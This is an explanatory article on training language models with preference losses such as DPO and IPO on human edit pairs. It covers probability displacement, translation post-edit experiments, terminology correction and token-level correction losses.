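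One experiment tested whether the score finds harmful pairs. DPO training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests instead lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Dropping the pairs with high scores prevented the fall and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. Measures based on shared tokens did not identify the pairs responsible. A developer therefore can't expect to find the dangerous edit pairs by edit distance, even though nearly all edit pairs look similar on that measure.

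### A proof with a bag of words

In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analyze a much simpler model that ignores word order. Each word has a score, and a text's probability depends only on how often each word appears in it. If the revision is "the climb was very hard" and the original is "the climb was very difficult", four words appear equally often in both, so training doesn't change their scores. Each training step raises the score of "hard" and lowers the score of "difficult" by the same amount.

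If the vocabulary contains only these six words and every text has five, the probabilities change like this:

| Increase in the score of "hard" | Revision | Original | "hard hard hard hard hard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 7,776 | 1 in 7,776 | 1 in 7,776 |
| 1 | 1 in 6,573 | 1 in 48,568 | 1 in 120 |
| 2 | 1 in 27,511 | 1 in 1.5 million | 1 in 9 |
| 3 | 1 in 408,000 | 1 in 164 million | 1 in 2.5 |

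The revision's probability rises slightly at first and then falls, because texts with more copies of "hard" gain probability faster. The original's probability falls even faster, so the DPO loss decreases throughout. Fisch and colleagues prove that an upper limit on the chosen text's probability falls. In this example, the limit falls from 1 to 0.02 as the score of "hard" rises by one point. They do not prove that the probability itself falls at every step, and the table shows that it need not. They also show that the chosen text's probability falls faster when the two texts are similar, so stopping training early enough to protect similar pairs would leave the model undertrained on the others.

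A language model does take account of word order, so the example proves only that the DPO loss itself doesn't prevent this outcome. The models Misra and colleagues trained with DPO on simulated edits did tend to repeat themselves, but their experiment doesn't establish why.

Fisch and colleagues also consider a model with enough parameters to treat every response separately, trained on data where no response is chosen in one pair and rejected in another. The DPO loss then approaches its minimum as the probability of the rejected responses approaches zero, no matter how improbable the chosen ones have become. The weight on drift, $\beta$, affects only how quickly this happens. Edit pairs nearly meet the condition on the data, since a revision rarely appears as the original in another pair.

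Their remedy is to fit a reward model first and then train the language model until its lead $m$ matches the difference between the reward model's two scores. A larger lead raises the loss. In their tests, this method did about as well as DPO on unbiased data, and better when the preferred summaries in the training data were misleadingly long or short. But a reward model trained on edit pairs could still reward the editors' habits.

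### What later work has established

Research since 2024 has established the effect more firmly than its cause. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report both responses losing probability. In *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), both lost probability in Pythia-410M, a small model, even as the gap between them grew, and probability became concentrated on outputs the model was already confident in. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) explains this mathematically, showing that the lost probability can move to whichever response was most likely before DPO, whether or not anyone prefers it. The result of DPO therefore depends heavily on the earlier fine-tuning.

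A single DPO step on one pair usually raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one step did this but also raised the probability of other responses with a similar meaning. Over a large dataset, these side effects could add up until some chosen responses become less likely. This can't be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues saw large drops in the chosen response's probability with only one prompt, though over a full training run rather than a single step.

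The role of similar pairs is also less certain than the early papers suggested. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) notes that several groups blame similar pairs for displacement but measure similarity in different ways. It describes Razin and colleagues' results as suggesting that such pairs "might contribute more than others". Edit pairs are similar by any count of shared words, but whether they are similar in the way that causes displacement depends on the model.

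### An experiment with translators' edits

Berger and colleagues tested preference training on the real English–German and English–Russian post-edits described earlier. Translators had left some segments unchanged, including more than half of the Russian ones. The researchers kept these segments because SFT can learn from them, even though a preference loss can't.

The researchers trained Tower Base, a multilingual language model, in five ways: SFT on the post-edits, a preference loss alone, the two losses added together, SFT followed by the preference loss, and SFT followed by the added losses. Their preference loss was not DPO but identity preference optimization (IPO):

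$$\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the texts grows, while IPO's is lowest at a gap of $1/(2\beta)$ and rises beyond it. Berger and colleagues chose IPO because they regard post-edits as deterministic preferences, so no opposing labels would stop the gap from growing under DPO.

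The table gives scores from XCOMET-XXL, an automatic measure of translation quality (higher is better). It also shows how often each model gave the post-edit a higher average log-probability per token than the machine translation, counting only test pairs in which the two differ.

| Translations | German score | Post-edit favored, German | Russian score | Post-edit favored, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
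| Machine translations in the data | 94.47 | – | 91.35 | – |
| Translators' post-edits | 97.01 | – | 93.78 | – |
| Tower Base, untrained | 94.75 | 57.8% | 65.07 | 59.5% |
| SFT | 97.01 | 61.7% | 93.55 | 57.2% |
| Preference loss alone | 97.18 | 68.3% | 72.90 | 62.3% |
| Both losses added | 97.51 | 67.6% | 93.73 | 62.3% |
| SFT, then preference loss | 97.48 | 69.9% | 94.40 | 63.0% |
| SFT, then both losses | 97.57 | 69.3% | 94.76 | 68.4% |

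SFT raised the scores to about the level of the post-edits, but it did little to make the model favor the post-edits over the machine translations they had replaced. For German, it made both more probable, although the model never saw the machine translations in training. The two are so close in wording and meaning that raising the probability of one also raised that of the other. For Russian, the machine translations gained more than the post-edits did. The share of pairs in which the model favored the post-edit fell slightly, though by less than the margin of error.

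The preference loss alone had the opposite effect on German. It widened the gap between the post-edit and the machine translation but made both less probable. Berger and colleagues suggest that lowering the machine translation's probability also lowered the post-edit's, or that the model could only separate the two by moving probability to other translations. The German scores rose anyway, so output doesn't always get worse when the chosen text becomes less probable.

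Training with the preference loss alone failed in Russian. Untrained Tower Base often translated its instructions into Russian instead of the text it was given. Learning which of two translations is better did little to teach it the task, and its score reached only 72.90. SFT fixed this almost entirely, and preference training afterwards added about another point.

SFT followed by preference training gave the best results in both languages. In German, it made the post-edits more probable than they were before training, while the machine translations stayed about as probable or became less so. The average token in a German post-edit went from being 5% more probable than the average token in the machine translation to 17% more probable. The model still favored the machine translation in about 30% of the test pairs. It did the same in 32% of the training pairs, so it had not simply memorized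 the labels.

The fixed target probably mattered less than the researchers' reasoning implies. They set $\beta$ to 0.1, which makes the target gap 5, and they averaged log-probabilities over the tokens of each text. Relative to the starting model, the average gap on test pairs grew by at most 0.11 for German and 0.26 for Russian. To reach 5, the revised text's tokens would have to become, on average, about 148 times more probable relative to the original's, which is unrealistic when most tokens are the same. Training stopped because the researchers ended each run when its score on separate development data stopped improving.

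They also point out that a single target may not suit every pair. If two translations share a long opening, the whole gap has to come from the few remaining tokens, whereas every token can contribute when the texts are unrelated.

The main weakness is that nobody read the translations for this evaluation. A second automatic measure, MetricX, gave broadly the same results. But the researchers used a smaller version of XCOMET to decide when to stop training, which may have favored models that do well on XCOMET and related measures. Scores on measures that count matching words fell after preference training, although the researchers noticed no clear difference in quality. The best German model scored 97.57 and the translators 97.01, but this isn't evidence that readers would prefer the model's translations.

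### Directing the training at the correction

Since the changed tokens reflect the editor's judgement, a developer can give them more weight in the loss. *RLHF-V* (2023) does this for models that describe images, using responses in which annotators corrected only the passages that described things not in the picture. The data cover about 1,400 prompts, and the responses average 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. The developers report that their model surpassed others trained on ten times as much preference data.

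In the 200-token example, the year accounts for 1.4 of the 2.6 points of difference, or 54%. Multiplying the year's term by five would raise that share to 85%. Weighting changed tokens this way would help less with a typical edit log, because it would emphasize the change from "difficult" to "hard" just as strongly. The RLHF-V annotators had a narrow task, so most of what they changed was probably factual errors.

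*Beyond Saying Less* (2026) raises the same concern about reinforcement learning, arguing that one reward for a whole response is too coarse when invented details are a small part of an otherwise accurate description.

Another approach is to make the pairs differ as little as possible. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) introduces CLAIR, a method in which a stronger language model makes small improvements to a weaker model's response while keeping most of it. The resulting pairs were much closer, by both word overlap and edit distance, than those from the other methods compared. The paper contrasts this with the human edits for Llama 3.1, which seem to have aimed for a large improvement rather than a small difference.

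A close pair makes it clearer what the label refers to. If the two Everest answers differ only in the year, the model can't learn from the label to prefer short answers. But Pal and colleagues blamed this closeness for the chosen text's loss of probability. Developers can use close pairs and avoid that loss if they add an SFT term or otherwise keep the chosen text's probability from falling. CLAIR's revisions come from a model, so someone still has to check that they are improvements.

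### Correcting terminology

Some commercial edits have a purpose narrow enough to target directly. *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues, 2025) uses edits from the software company SAP, where the right translation of a term depends on context. The company's dictionary has 27 German translations of "transfer", for example. The researchers selected 123,518 segments in which the machine translation used one of the dictionary's translations of a term and the translator replaced it with another.

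The researchers first trained Tower Base on the complete post-edits, which raised its accuracy on terms from 36.1% to 53.7%. The model chose a term from the dictionary 94.4% of the time, but in 34.4% of cases it made the same mistake as the original machine translation. To correct these mistakes, they continued training with several combinations of SFT and a preference loss, applying each to the whole text, to the term alone, or to both.

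| Further training | Term accuracy | Translation quality (COMET) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 83.14 |
| SFT on terms | 56.1% | 82.74 |
| SFT on whole texts and on terms | 55.8% | 83.01 |
| SFT and preference loss, both on whole texts | 54.6% | 82.65 |
| SFT and preference loss, both on terms | 55.9% | 82.62 |
| SFT on whole texts, preference loss on terms | 55.6% | 83.15 |
| All four losses | 56.3% | 83.03 |

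Only the last two combinations improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount without a significant loss of quality. Training on terms alone damaged the rest of the translation, presumably because nothing in the training constrained the other words. Applying the preference loss to whole texts gave the lowest accuracy of the six. For this task, it was better to apply the preference loss to the correction and use SFT to preserve everything else.

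The gain from preference training is small. The first round of SFT added 17.6 points of accuracy, and the best later combination added another 2.6. SFT on whole texts and terms, with no preference loss, came within half a point of that combination. Translators differ in the terms they use, so some of the remaining errors may be legitimate alternatives.

Berger and colleagues also found that the squared error could overwhelm the SFT term when the target gap was distant, because the squared error's gradient grows with the distance to the target. They replaced it with a loss whose gradient stays constant far from the target. They also dropped the frozen starting model from the formula, since it would have kept the model close to the mistakes they wanted to remove.

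### Training only where the response goes wrong

In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) apply the main training loss only to the tokens an editor has corrected. A model writes out its reasoning on a problem under an instruction such as "reason in Chinese" or "use no commas". The editor finds the first place where the reasoning breaks the instruction and replaces as little as possible, on average fewer than two tokens. The model then continues from the corrected text, and if it breaks the instruction again, the editor makes another correction. A second loss term keeps the rest of the text close to what the starting model would write.

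The researchers compared this with SFT on the same corrected texts from beginning to end. The table shows results for Qwen3-32B.

| Training | Follows instructions like those in training | Follows new kinds of instruction | Olympiad mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2% | 61% |
| SFT on the full texts | 40% | 5% | 61% |
| Corrections only, fixed set | 87% | 68% | 57% |
| Corrections only, collected during training | 97% | 34% | 59% |

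Full-text SFT and the fixed set of corrections use the same texts, so the improvement from 40% to 87% comes from the loss functions. The corrected tokens are a tiny fraction of each text and the rest are the model's own words, so the corrections have little effect when every token counts equally. Removing the term that limits drift lowered success on new kinds of instruction from 68% to 30%.

The editors in this study were scripts and GPT-5, and the instructions were mostly easy to check, so the results may not carry over to human editing. People revise a finished response, often in several places, and leave later sentences that the model might have written differently after the first correction. A developer could still truncate both texts in each edit pair at the first change. For the corrected year, this gives a clear example in which "1953" is preferred to "1954" after the same opening.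 Truncation works badly when the edit is a deletion. Where the Everest editor removed the sentence about the expedition, the original continues with "They" and the revision with "The", and training on that one word would teach the model almost nothing about length.

Yakovleva and colleagues also give a DPO version, which compares the corrected tokens with the tokens they replaced. They have not tested it. It would remove the shared opening and the later tokens from the lead, leaving only the row for the year in the 200-token example. It wouldn't remove the risk of collapse, because Razin and colleagues saw the chosen token's probability collapse when two similar tokens followed the same text.

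### When the revisions alone are enough

Keeping the original as the rejected text is worthwhile only if it adds something the revision lacks. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested how much each side of a pair matters. They used a reward model to sort each prompt's responses into five quality levels, built datasets from different combinations, and trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each. Before training, the model scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that adjusts for response length.

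With prompts from UltraFeedback, they first fixed the chosen response at the best level and varied the rejected one, and the scores stayed between 33.6 and 36.5. When they fixed the rejected response at the worst level and varied the chosen one, the scores ranged from 25.8 to 36.5. In a further test, they improved the chosen responses while keeping the quality gap roughly constant, which added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap with the same chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

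Quality here means a reward model's score, and the pairs were separate responses, not edits. Still, the result suggests that partly corrected revisions may help less than fully corrected ones, even when the preference labels are right.

Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO becomes almost the same as SFT plus a penalty for drift when the chosen responses are fixed and the model being trained keeps writing new rejected ones. Because a model's probabilities must add up to one, the updates that lower the probability of each rejected response cancel out over many samples, leaving only those that raise the probability of the chosen responses. In their test, the two methods scored 37.6 and 35.8 on UltraFeedback prompts and 19.0 and 18.7 on another set.

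Their proof assumes that the chosen and rejected responses are independent, which edit pairs are not. At the first training step, though, the cancellation doesn't need that assumption. If the model being trained wrote all the originals, the first DPO step on the edit pairs points, on average, in the same direction as SFT on every final text, including the drafts that editors left unchanged. The DPO step has less random variation because the 119 tokens before the corrected year cancel within each pair, while SFT needs many examples to average out their influence. After the first step the two methods diverge, unless the developer keeps collecting edits to the model's new responses.

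SFT on the revisions is therefore a reasonable choice when the model can't yet do the task, as with Tower Base in Russian. It is also reasonable when the revisions are consistently good enough to imitate, which is where Misra and colleagues' theory also favors it. SFT is also safer when an older model wrote the originals and the current one no longer makes the same mistakes, because making the originals less likely then corrects nothing and may make good wording less likely too.

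A developer can check this by training on the revisions first, giving the model new prompts of the same kind, and counting how often it repeats the errors that editors had removed. If it rarely does, training on the originals as well would add little. In the terminology study, the model repeated the errors in about a third of cases, often enough to justify trying a preference loss.
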